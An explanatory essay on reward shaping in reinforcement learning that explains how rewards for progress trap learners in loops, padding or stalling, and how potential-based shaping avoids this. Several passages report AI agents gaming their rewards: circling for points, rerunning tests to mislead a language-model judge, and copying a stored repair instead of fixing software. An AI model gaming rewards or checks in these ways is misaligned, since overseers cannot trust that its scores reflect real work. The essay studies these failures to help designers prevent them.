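# How overseers who reward visible signs of progress trap learners in repetitive behavior

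## How can rewarding progress stop a learner from finishing?

Teachers, animal trainers and engineers who train computer programs often reward progress toward a goal as well as the goal itself. This usually speeds up learning, but it can also let the learner earn more reward by repeating a step than by finishing the task. The learner is the animal, person or program whose behavior the reward changes. The overseer gives the reward, and can be a person such as a teacher or rater, a formula that a programmer wrote, or a model that has learned to score behavior.

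Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary dog called Fido. Fido's owner wants him to walk along a path to the house and keep off the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit every time he moves along the path toward the house. Fido will eventually learn the whole route if he takes the biscuits as hints about which moves are correct. But if he just wants as many biscuits as he can get, he does better by walking back and forth than by going into the house, where the biscuits stop. A step back earns nothing, but it lets him earn another biscuit by stepping forward again, and he can repeat this for as long as his owner keeps giving him biscuits. Researchers call this pattern, in which the learner returns to where it began with a net gain in reward, a positive reward cycle.

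### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. The name refers to both a theory of how animals learn and a family of methods for training programs, and both use the same few terms.

A state is the situation the learner is in, and an action is something it can do there. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its state might be its location and battery charge, and an action might be driving off in some direction. Each action takes the learner to a next state and may bring a reward, which is a number. A negative number is a punishment. A policy is a rule for what the learner does in each state. Two possible policies for Fido are "step toward the house, and at the door go in" and "at the third paving stone step forward, at the fourth step back."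 An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends at the goal, at a failure or at a time limit.

What a reward-maximizing learner tries to increase is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a biscuit that comes ten steps later than the next one counts for about a third as much. With γ = 0, only the next biscuit counts. A high discount factor makes a learner patient, but patience alone won't get Fido into the house, because the biscuits he can earn by pacing lie in the future too.

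### Why overseers reward progress at all

The owner could stop the pacing by giving Fido a biscuit only once he is inside, or by punishing him enough for walking backward. Ho and colleagues mention both fixes. But a beginner rewarded only at the end may never get there. A program that learns from scratch starts out acting more or less at random, and it can't learn from a reward it never receives.

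The video game NetHack is an extreme case. To win, which players call Ascension, the player has to take an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon full of monsters and traps and carry it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win. But according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behavior, wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives a program no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train programs on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends through the dungeon.

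Designers of newer systems face the same problem in a milder form. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks, to recover when something goes wrong. A completed task can earn a reward of 1, while an unfinished attempt can earn up to 0.3, in proportion to how many of the required actions the agent carried out. Without this partial credit, every attempt at the same task earned the same reward in 38% of the training tasks, so the rewards didn't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The designers evidently saw the risk of repetition too, since an agent that makes the same call four or more times gets no reward.

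Adding rewards for progress to a reward for the outcome is called reward shaping, and animal trainers do it all the time. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers: the owner first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going in and picking up the slippers, and then for the whole errand including the delivery. The owner keeps raising the bar while watching the dog. The same slides question whether such constant adjustment is practical with robots and algorithms. I think this difference matters a good deal

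, because an owner who notices Fido pacing can stop handing out biscuits, while a fixed formula goes on paying.

### Three signs of progress and three ways to get stuck

Overseers can reward effort, direction or partial completion.

Signs of effort include the time spent, the length of an answer and the number of attempts. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a training method in which a language model helps judge whether an agent has followed a good working procedure, such as repeatedly trying to fix a fault and then testing again. An agent can mislead the model by running the same test command repeatedly without fixing anything.

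Fido's owner rewards direction, meaning movement toward the goal. In a well-known computer version from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that they rewarded the program for riding toward the target and did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

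Partial completion means that part of the task is finished. For example, the slippers are out of the closet, or the agent has carried out four of the six required actions.

Bad outcomes also come in three forms, which don't match the signs one to one. In looping, the learner repeats a rewarded sequence. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), on teaching robots, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. It ejects the dirt and cleans it up again instead of going on to the next room.

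Padding is adding steps that earn reward but contribute nothing. A student who gets marks for showing the working may write ten lines where three would do. Padding is easy to overlook because the student still reaches the answer, and often it only wastes time. It is more serious when time is short, because the extra steps can use up the time the learner needs to finish.

A learner stalls when it stops at a partial result that has already earned a large reward. A builder who has received most of the price before the roof is on has little reason to come back and finish. Stalling can earn even more when the overseer keeps rewarding work already done. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, study agents that gather evidence from a series of images and then answer a question. They prove that if the overseer rewards an agent at every step for all the progress it currently holds, an agent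 that gathers all the evidence at once and never answers can earn more than one that works steadily and answers at the last step. This holds whenever the answer carries less than half of the total credit and the episode is long enough.

Real cases can mix these forms. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring programs in a 2021 NetHack competition "camped" in the early levels of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over. They looped by repeating a rewarded action and stalled by staying at an early stage of the game.

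### How this differs from other reward hacking

Reward hacking is gaining reward in a way that does not serve the overseer's purpose in giving it. Dharna and colleagues divide it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and the learner collects it through behavior that the scoring rules allow. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the learner skip the challenge. The progress trap belongs mostly to the first kind. The rewarded sign in this trap is a real part of doing the task well, and it becomes worthless only when the learner repeats it needlessly or never goes on to the rest of the task.

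In the video game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of programs for damaging enemy units, which was sensible because nobody wins a battle without doing damage. But some enemy units have shields that recover over time. The programs learned to hold off from destroying these units, let the shields recover and then damage them again. Doing damage was still part of the work the researchers wanted to encourage, unlike what the agents in *Maco-RL* (2026) did when they had to repair software and instead looked up the finished repair in the project's stored history.

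This makes the trap hard to spot from a short sample of behavior. Fido's step toward the house looks the same whether he is about to go in or turn around. An overseer who judges one step at a time may judge every step correctly and still reward a walk that never ends. The overseer also can't simply punish these signs of progress, because a learner that does the job properly has to produce them too.

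### Testing whether the reward caused the repetition

A learner can also go round in circles for other reasons. It may never have found the goal, so circling is the best thing it has tried so far, which engineers call poor exploration. Or it may lack the skill for the next step, like a robot vacuum that keeps driving at a doorstep too high for it to climb. A larger reward for going through the door would not help that robot.

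Ng's Stanford lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning* gives a way to separate these explanations. In his example, a team trains a helicopter controller in a simulator, and it flies worse than a human pilot. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly outdoors, the problem is the simulator. If it also flies badly in the simulator, the team should score both the pilot and the controller on the measure used to train the controller. If the pilot scores better, the learning method has failed to find behavior that the measure already favors. If the controller scores at least as well despite flying worse, the measure is wrong.

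The boat-racing game CoastRunners allows this comparison. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned the game from its score, which rises when a boat hits targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and did not finish the race, yet its score was on average 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course in the normal way. By Ng's test, the fault lies in the reward. The case of the NetHack campers is less clear without knowing what a player who achieves Ascension scores. If that score is far higher than the campers' scores, weakness at the game explains at least part of their behavior.

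Ng's comparison can still miss a problem with the reward. Even when finishing earns more reward than looping, a learner may get stuck in the loop because it gets the small rewards early and often and hardly ever reaches the large one. Under that comparison, the fault would lie with the learning method, even though a different reward might have got the learner out. A more direct test is to change the reward, keep everything else the same and see what happens to the behavior.

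*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports such an experiment with agents that edit video. When the progress reward had a fixed weight throughout training, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell after the thirtieth update of the model. These agents ended up worse than agents trained on the outcome alone on all but one type of task. When the researchers instead faded the progress reward out between the twentieth and thirtieth updates, the average score on three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on the outcome alone. This is fairly good evidence that keeping the progress reward on made the agents worse, but how it did so is less certain. The researchers suggest that the agents may have overused the rewarded behaviors and run out of steps, which would be padding.

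Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their image-reading agents, changing the progress reward and keeping the starting model and the amount of training the same. Of 500 test tasks, agents rewarded only for changes in progress completed 25.8%, agents with no progress reward completed 23.8%, and agents rewarded at every step for progress they had already made completed 22.6%. Repeatedly rewarding old progress may have been worse than not rewarding progress at all, but the gap between these last two groups is only six tasks and could be chance. Completion rates also don't show whether the agents were stalling, because an agent can fail a task for many reasons. Showing that would require counting the failed attempts in which agents had the evidence and never answered.

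## When does a loop pay more than finishing?

A reward-maximizing learner stays in a loop whenever looping has a higher return than finishing. The return from looping depends on how much reward each round gives, how long a round takes and how patient the learner is.

Suppose one round takes n steps and pays r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ. At the start of the round, its discounted reward is

C = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

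The second round pays the same amounts, but each of them comes n steps later, so that round is worth only γⁿC. The third is worth γ²ⁿC. If the learner can go on forever, the whole series adds up to

C + γⁿC + γ²ⁿC + … = C / (1 − γⁿ)

The loop traps the learner when this number is larger than the return from finishing.

### Five positions in a row

As a simple example, Fido walks along five positions, numbered 1 to 5, with the house at 5. He gets 1 biscuit for each forward step that takes him to position 2, 3 or 4, and nothing for a step back. Going into the house earns him a prize of G biscuits and ends the episode.

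The choice that matters comes at position 4, next to the house. If Fido goes in, he gets G at once. If he paces, he steps back to 3 and gets nothing, then steps forward to 4 and gets 1 biscuit. The biscuit comes on the second step of this two-step loop, so C = 0 + γ × 1 = γ. Pacing forever is therefore worth γ/(1 − γ²), and Fido goes in only if G is larger than that.

| Discount factor γ | What pacing is worth, and so what G must exceed |
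|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 |
| 0.95 | 9.74 |
| 0.99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 499.75 |
| 1 | no finite prize is enough |

These numbers are easier to understand if we read the discount factor as a chance of interruption. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that a discount factor of γ reflects an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. With γ = 0.99, the chance is 1 percent per step, so Fido can expect about a hundred more steps. Half will be forward steps, which makes about 50 biscuits.

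With γ = 1 he expects no interruption, and the biscuits from pacing add up without limit. Klassen draws a similar row of five positions for a bicycle, with no discounting. The rider loses 1 point on every step and earns 3 for each forward step, except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 100. A step back followed by a step forward gains the rider 1 point overall, so enough round trips will earn more than reaching the goal, however large its reward.

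Fido could also pace for a while and then go in. One round of pacing followed by the house is worth γ + γ²G, which is more than G exactly when G is below γ/(1 − γ²), the same threshold as before. If one round of pacing is worth the delay, so is the next one, and he never goes in.

### What a time limit changes

Now suppose the owner ends the walk after a fixed number of steps, and Fido can tell how many are left. The threshold for going in at once stays the same as long as he has time for another round and the step into the house. If the prize is below the threshold, he no longer paces forever but goes in just before the end, because by then another round would earn him at most one biscuit. Any prize of more than one biscuit therefore gets him into the house eventually. The loop now only delays him, which may be harmless on a garden path but is a problem if the owner is paying by the hour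 or if something can go wrong at the last moment.

If Fido can't tell the time and must either go in at the first opportunity or pace until the owner stops him, the prize for going in has to exceed everything he could earn by pacing. With 100 steps left and no discounting, pacing earns 50 biscuits, so the prize has to exceed 50. With 200 steps left, it has to exceed 100. A time limit therefore makes a finite prize sufficient, but the size of that prize grows with the time allowed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies progress rewards written by language models, similarly warns that bonuses a learner can collect at every step can favor longer attempts or a delayed finish.

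### Charging for the step back

The owner can also remove the loop by taking away f biscuits for each backward step. A round of pacing from position 4 is then worth γ − f. If the penalty is at least γ, this is zero or negative, and any prize is enough to make finishing better. The penalty can be slightly smaller than one biscuit because Fido loses it one step before he earns the biscuit back.

A smaller fine can work if the prize is large enough. With γ = 0.99 and a prize of 10, a fine of 0.8 lowers the value of pacing from 49.75 to about 9.5, so Fido goes in. The full fine of 1 works for every discount factor, so the owner doesn't need to know how patient Fido is or how much he values the house.

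But the penalty has to apply to every way of moving backward. If Fido can return to position 3 through the flowerbeds without a penalty, the loop is rewarding again. Potential-based shaping prevents this by giving each state a score and penalizing any drop in that score, however it happens.

### The loop in a controlled experiment

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested almost exactly this reward on a computer. Their agent had to cross a small grid to the opposite corner, through a single gap in a wall. It could see only nearby squares and had no memory, and each attempt ended after 324 steps. Reaching the goal earned just under 1 point if the agent was quick and less if it was slow. The agent also received a bonus for every step that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal, and lost nothing for moving away. The bonuses for one direct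 walk added up to 1 point.

The agent needs six actions to pace between two neighboring squares: a step, two quarter turns, a step back and two more quarter turns. One round earns at most 0.118, so by the loop formula, pacing forever is worth about 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or 2.0. A direct walk to the goal is worth nearly as much, slightly less than 2, counting both the bonuses and the prize.

None of the 10 agents trained with this bonus learned to reach the goal, and neither did any of another 10 on a version of the task with lava in place of the wall. When tested, these agents went round in circles in nearly every attempt. Agents trained without any bonus reached the goal in 100 percent of their final tests on the first task and 76 percent on the second. Only the reward differed, so this is strong evidence that the bonus caused the failure.

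The size of the bonuses suggests why looping beat finishing by so much. Attempts that ran out of time collected between 11.0 and 11.5 points in bonuses. Pacing between two squares for 324 steps would have earned at most 6.4, so the agents must have found better loops. A longer loop spends a smaller share of its actions on turning. Walking three squares each way takes ten actions and earns up to 0.35 per round. Repeated forever, that loop is worth up to 3.7, well above the return from finishing.

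### A bicycle, a soccer robot and a boat

Engineers met this problem long before anyone tested it so cleanly. The program in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) controlled a simulated bicycle by turning the handlebars and leaning. Randløv's Danish magazine article from the same year, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reported that the program fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

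The program started circling when the researchers also rewarded it for riding toward a target. Klassen quotes them as saying that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

Suppose the reward is proportional to the ground gained toward a distant target. On a circle with a radius of 20 meters, the bicycle is rewarded for getting 40 meters closer on one half of each lap and isn't penalized for moving 40 meters away on the other half. Riding straight at the target earns about three times as much reward per meter, but the reward stops when the bicycle arrives, while a circling bicycle can keep earning it. The reward probably wasn't the only reason the program kept circling. Randløv and Alstrøm also pointed out that circles of a certain size are very stable on a bicycle, so circling also helped a program that had fallen hundreds of times stay upright.

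The soccer robot example is less well documented. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper Klassen's slides present, had it from David Andre and Astro Teller in a personal communication. Because possession matters in soccer, Andre and Teller had rewarded their robot for touching the ball. It learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate," touching it as often as possible. We don't know the size of the reward or the number of touches, but the example is still useful because each round of the loop is extremely short. A robot that touches the ball every second step earns 25 rewards in 50 steps, while a robot that spends 50 steps on an attack earns rewards for only a few touches, plus the reward for a goal if it scores.

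Unlike the other two, OpenAI's boat had no added progress reward. CoastRunners came with its own score, and OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The boat circled in a lagoon with three targets, and the time they took to reappear set the length of a useful round. If they had taken twice as long, each round would have taken longer or earned fewer points, and finishing the race might have scored higher.

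### Why a larger prize is a fragile repair

A larger reward for finishing is the obvious fix in all three cases, and it can work. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes small humanoid robots that learned to play one against one. The designers gave scoring a weight of 1000 and moving toward the ball a weight of 0.05, multiplied by the robot's speed. At a speed of 1, a robot would have to move toward the ball for 20,000 steps to earn as much as it does for one goal.

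It is hard to know how large the prize must be, because that depends on the discount factor, γ. A prize of 10 gets Fido into the house at γ = 0.9 but stops working once γ rises above about 0.951. Engineers often raise γ to make a learner give more weight to distant results. Doing so can bring back a loop that the prize had removed, even if the rewards stay the same.

More time can have the same effect. Suppose CoastRunners had awarded a bonus for finishing, that the human players all finished, and that the boat earned nearly all its points by circling. The boat outscored the players by about 20 percent, so a bonus slightly larger than the gap would have put them ahead. But if each attempt had lasted twice as long, the boat could have scored about twice as much by circling, while finishing would have earned no more than before. The bonus would then have had to be about seven times as large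 to put the players ahead.

The learner may also find its loop far from the goal, which reduces the value of finishing. If a loop worth as much as Fido's is 50 steps from the finish, with no rewards on the way, then at γ = 0.99 the prize counts for about 60 percent of its face value and has to exceed 82 instead of 49.75. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth much less, but the prize counts for only about half a percent of its face value and has to exceed 900. So although a low discount factor weakens loops close to the goal, it can make a distant one harder to beat.

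The risk of failing on the way to the goal can also make a loop the better choice. Parr (2024), in the Brown University slides *Shaping*, gives a different version of the bicycle story, in which the program earns extra reward for balancing. Parr notes that if turning toward the target risks a fall, going in circles may be the best policy. If only half of all attempts to finish succeed and a failure ends the episode, the prize must be twice as large to be worth as much as a certain one. Parr calls balancing the sizes of the rewards "tricky in practice."

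An engineer who accounts for all this still has to know which loop earns the most. In the grid experiment, a prize for reaching the goal that just beat pacing between two squares would have been too small, because longer loops earned more. The designers of the racing benchmark hadn't known that circling in a lagoon could earn more than finishing the race. A larger prize also has no effect on a learner that has never reached the goal.

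Andre and Teller avoided much of this guesswork in a soccer program they entered in the 1998 RoboCup, a competition for soccer-playing robots and programs. Their method, genetic programming, scores whole games and breeds new programs from those that do well. In *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), they explain that they ranked what they wanted from least to most important: getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponents' half, moving at all, scoring and winning. They then scaled the scores so that each item outweighed all the earlier ones combined. The score for kicking had a fixed range, so a player could not make up for a missing goal by kicking the ball a thousand times. In a longer version of the paper, they add that a kick earned credit only if the player saw the ball roll out of kicking range. A robot would have earned nothing for vibrating against the ball. Andre and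 Teller don't connect this rule to the earlier robot, though it would have been a sensible lesson to draw.

Their team finished in the middle of the field, with one win, one loss and one draw. The ranking worked because it limited the total reward for signs of progress. *ELLA* (2021), a method that trains programs to follow instructions by rewarding simpler subtasks, sets a similar limit by giving at most one bonus per subtask in each attempt, however often the program repeats it. An engineer can then calculate the most a learner could earn without finishing and set the prize for finishing above that, allowing for delay and the risk of failure. If there is no limit, the engineer has to guess how long the learner will keep going.

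## Which progress rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

An engineer who limits every bonus still has to work out how large the prize must be. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a rule that makes this calculation unnecessary. An overseer who follows it can add progress rewards of any size without changing which policy is best.

The overseer first gives every state a score, called its potential and written Φ (the Greek letter phi). Usually the score is an estimate of how far the task has advanced. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, likens the scores to the heights of a landscape. On each step the learner then receives, on top of any reward from the task itself,

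F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Climbing usually earns a reward, and going downhill costs about as much as climbing back up will earn. This is potential-based shaping.

### Why the route makes no difference

Suppose a learner goes from state A to B, then to C and then to D. With the usual discounting, its three progress rewards add up to

(γΦ(B) − Φ(A)) + γ(γΦ(C) − Φ(B)) + γ²(γΦ(D) − Φ(C))

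If we multiply this out, γΦ(B) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(C). Both cancel, leaving γ³Φ(D) − Φ(A). Every further step cancels another term in the same way. After T steps, whatever happened in between, the total is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The learner can't change where it started, so Φ(first state) is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks toward zero as long as γ is below 1 and the scores stay within fixed limits. In a task that ends, the term is zero if the overseer gives the end state a score of zero. The progress rewards then lower every policy's return by the same amount, Φ(first state), so the policies keep their order.

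Klassen points out that the gap between a merely good policy and the best one also stays the same, so a policy that fell 2 points short still does. This holds even when outcomes depend on chance, because the progress rewards add up to the same total for every possible sequence of states, and therefore on average. But when γ = 1, later rewards aren't discounted, so the proof only works if every attempt eventually ends.

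### Fido's biscuits become a loan

Fido's owner can apply this rule to the path with five positions. She sets the potential of positions 1 to 4 to their number of steps from the start, which is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The house, at position 5, has a potential of 0 because the walk ends there. With γ = 0.9, Fido's progress rewards are as follows.

| Move | Progress reward |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 |
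| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| 4 back to 3 | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 |
| Waiting at 4 | 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 |
| 4 into the house | 0 − 3 = −3 |

Fido gives back 3 biscuits when he goes into the house because the earlier biscuits were only a loan. Discounted to the start of the walk, the biscuits he earns for the three forward steps are worth 0.9 + 0.72 + 0.567 = 2.187. The 3 biscuits he gives back after those steps are also worth 3 × 0.729 = 2.187. The 0.3 biscuits he loses by waiting are the interest on his loan.

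At position 4, he now loses 1.2 biscuits and gains 0.7 on the next step in each round of pacing, a discounted loss of 0.57. By the loop formula, pacing forever adds −0.57/(1 − 0.81), or −3. Waiting forever adds −0.3/(1 − 0.9), also −3. Going in adds −3 plus the prize of G biscuits, so it is the best choice for any prize above zero. Under the old reward, the prize had to exceed 4.74. The new result holds for every discount factor below 1.

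A loop can still earn some reward under this rule. Suppose the owner sets each position's potential to minus its distance from the house, so that position 4 has a potential of −1 and position 3 has −2. One round of pacing earns Fido 0.19 biscuits, and pacing forever earns him 1. But going straight in also earns him 1 biscuit, plus the prize. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also corrects the common claim that loops earn no shaping reward. The rule only ensures that looping can't earn the learner more shaping reward than doing something else.

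Rewards that cancel out in the end are still useful because they give the learner feedback early. A dog that has never been inside the house learns from its first steps which direction is promising. Bahrpeyma describes an analysis by Laud and DeJong (2003) of the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. When this number is small, the learning time depends on the size of a critical part of the task instead of the whole task.

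### No other form is safe in every task

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any progress reward without this form, there is some task in which adding the reward changes the best policy.

The main idea is easiest to see when the bonus F depends only on where a step starts and ends, and the learner can go from any state to any other. Suppose that from each state s, the bonuses add up to the same discounted total, −Φ(s), however the learner behaves. This total must equal the bonus for the next step plus γ times the total from the state s′ that it leads to. So −Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′), and therefore F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the rule. If a bonus breaks the rule, then from some state two ways of behaving must collect different totals. We can then choose task rewards that favor the behavior with the lower bonus, but by less than the difference between the totals, so that adding the bonus makes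 the other behavior score higher.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, study a program that decides when a language model should look something up, check its work or submit an answer. They similarly prove that a bonus for a particular action, such as checking, can change which policy is best. For example, suppose an answer would score 0.90 if submitted now and 0.88 if the program first used some of its budget on a needless check. A bonus of 0.05 for checking raises the second option to 0.93, so the needless check becomes the better choice. Yi and Song trained their program on the final score alone.

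The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in some tasks. Fido's original biscuits, for example, are harmless at γ = 0.9 if the prize is 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But the overseer has to know a lot about the task to pick a bonus that is safe only in certain tasks. The rule of Ng, Harada and Russell is useful because the overseer can apply it without knowing where each action leads.

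Other bonuses are safe if the overseer keeps a record of what it has given. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues called Generalized Reward Matching, which allows a bonus for almost anything as long as the overseer subtracts the full amount, increased to account for the delay, before the episode ends. A later method, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), corrects each bonus using the learner's estimates of which actions serve the task. According to Bahrpeyma, it kept the benefit of curiosity bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration-heavy video game where earlier corrections did no better than leaving the bonuses out. Its guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged depends on further assumptions about the training method.

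### A first guess that experience overwrites

Wiewiora found that potential-based shaping does the same thing as giving the learner a better first guess. The proof concerns Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterward. When the learner takes the action, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves the entry part of the way toward r plus γ times the best entry for s′. The size of the correction depends on the error

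r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

A learner that starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping reward has an extra term in its error, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose a second learner receives no shaping reward but starts with every entry set to its state's potential. Its best entry for s′ is higher than the first learner's by Φ(s′), and its entry for s is higher by Φ(s), which adds the same term to its error. If both have the same experiences, they make the same corrections throughout learning. Their entries for s always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action, so both learners rank the actions in the same order. The usual rules for occasionally trying other actions also depend only on the differences between entries, so the two learners behave alike.

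Experience gradually overwrites a first guess, whether good or bad, so potential-based shaping changes how fast a learner reaches the best policy but not which policy is best. It also can't repair a faulty outcome reward. OpenAI's boat circled in its lagoon because circling raised the game's own score. If circling was the best policy under that score, it would still be the best with the shaping added.

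A bad first guess can slow learning a lot. Suppose the prize for going into the house is only 1 biscuit and γ is still 0.9. At position 4, Fido loses 2 biscuits on balance by going in, because he gives back 3 and gets 1. He loses only 1.2 by stepping back. Pacing will lose him 3 biscuits in the long run, but he has to learn this from experience. Until then he may well pace in front of the house, as he did under the old reward. The theorem covers the policy that is best in the end, and a learner that stops training early may not have reached it.

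The owner set the potentials too high for such a small prize. The best potential for a state is the return a perfect learner would get from there. For a prize of 1, the best potentials at the four positions are 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Going in then gives a net reward of 0, while stepping back gives −0.19, so the right move looks better immediately. Klassen suggests approximating this ideal.

An overseer who knew the ideal potentials would hardly need to train the learner, but a rough estimate can be easy to make. Klassen describes how Ng, Harada and Russell did this for a program that had to cross a grid, losing 1 point per step. Each move succeeded 80 percent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps left by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. In a harder version, the program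 first had to collect four numbered flags in order, and they based the potential on the number of flags it had collected. The program's state included this number, so visiting an old flag again didn't raise the potential. An overseer can reward partial completion in the same way without rewarding the same part twice.

Wiewiora warns that in tasks with a goal to reach, starting values that are too low can make the time a learner needs to find the goal even once grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the values are too high and actions have predictable results, the time grows much more slowly. Wiewiora concludes that an engineer whose learner uses a table can set the starting values directly and skip the shaping rewards. Shaping may still be useful when a task has too many states for a table. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence between shaping and starting values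 may not hold in such tasks, for example when a neural network estimates the returns.

### Settling up at the end of an episode

The house is the farthest point on the path, so it would be natural to give it the highest potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this can go wrong. If an episode ends after N steps in a state whose potential isn't zero, the learner's return changes by

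γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

and the learner's own choices help determine the final state. In Grześ's example, a learner can end the episode in either of two states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000. The other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Leaving out what both options share, the first is now worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ. For any γ above about 0.1, the learner does better by choosing the ending that earns no outcome reward.

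The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Withholding the progress reward for the last step, as Grześ had suggested earlier, isn't enough, because the learner would keep the progress rewards it had collected before that step, and an unsuitable potential could still lead it to the wrong ending.

Grześ's rule also applies when time runs out. Suppose Fido has 20 steps, there is no discounting and the prize is 2 biscuits. His owner scores the house at zero, but if time runs out anywhere else, she lets him keep what he has. He can walk to position 4, next to the house, wait there and keep 3 biscuits. If he goes in, he gives back the 3 and gets 2, so he does better by waiting. If she takes back the 3 biscuits when time runs out, waiting earns him nothing in total and going in earns 2. Position 4 can still have a potential of 3 whenever the walk continues from there.

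The potential must also be zero when an attempt ends in failure. For example, a robot might be learning to lift a cup onto a shelf, with a potential that rises from 0 to 10 as the cup gets higher. Putting the cup on the shelf earns 5 points and ends the attempt with a potential of zero. Dropping the cup also ends the attempt. If the designer doesn't set the potential to zero in that case, dropping the cup just below the shelf earns the robot nearly 10 points, almost twice what it would get for putting the cup on the shelf.

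When every final potential is zero and only the goal earns an outcome reward, all attempts that miss the goal have the same return, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. A walk that ends at position 4 earns no more in total than one on which Fido never moved. The paper's method therefore leaves some final potentials above zero, giving up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning. This is fairly safe if there is only one goal and it has the highest potential, because the leftover potential then acts as an extra reward for reaching it. It is riskier if an attempt can also end in a near miss.

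### Changing the scores during training

Overseers often learn more about a task while training is under way, and may want to revise their scores. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that they can. The overseer has to use each state's potential as it stood when the learner arrived there:

F = γΦ(next state, on arrival) − Φ(current state, on arrival)

The same terms cancel as before. Devlin and Kudenko used random potentials that never settled to demonstrate that the learner can settle even when the potentials don't. Some researchers had assumed that the potentials must settle first.

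An overseer who changes a position's potential while the learner is there still has to subtract the old value when the learner leaves. Suppose there is no discounting, and Fido reaches position 3 when its potential is 2. His owner lowers it to 0 while he stands there. When he moves on to position 4, which has a potential of 3, she should subtract the 2 she credited to him on arrival and give him 1 biscuit. If she subtracts the new value of 0 instead, he gets 3 biscuits, two more than he should. If this keeps happening, he has found another rewarding loop.

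Computer programs can run into this problem because many store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns against updating the potential of the state the learner entered while keeping the old potential for the state it left. Recomputing both with the same version of the potential avoids this error. But each revision of the potential then changes the rewards slightly, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the learner copes with these changes.

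Potentials that change during training are no longer equivalent to a first guess at the learner's values, since starting values can't include later revisions. Devlin and Kudenko see this as an advantage, because a designer can guide the learner's exploration throughout training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes up this idea, building potentials with the help of a model that interprets both images and text and improving them as training continues.

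### Turning advice into scores

Many people find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a number. "Go right or down" is a natural instruction for crossing a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. But rewarding each of these moves creates the same kind of loop as Fido's biscuits did.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried this on a 20-by-20 grid in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Each move right or down earned 1 point, γ was 0.99, and an attempt ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps. Learners that received these points directly got worse during training as they discovered the loop.

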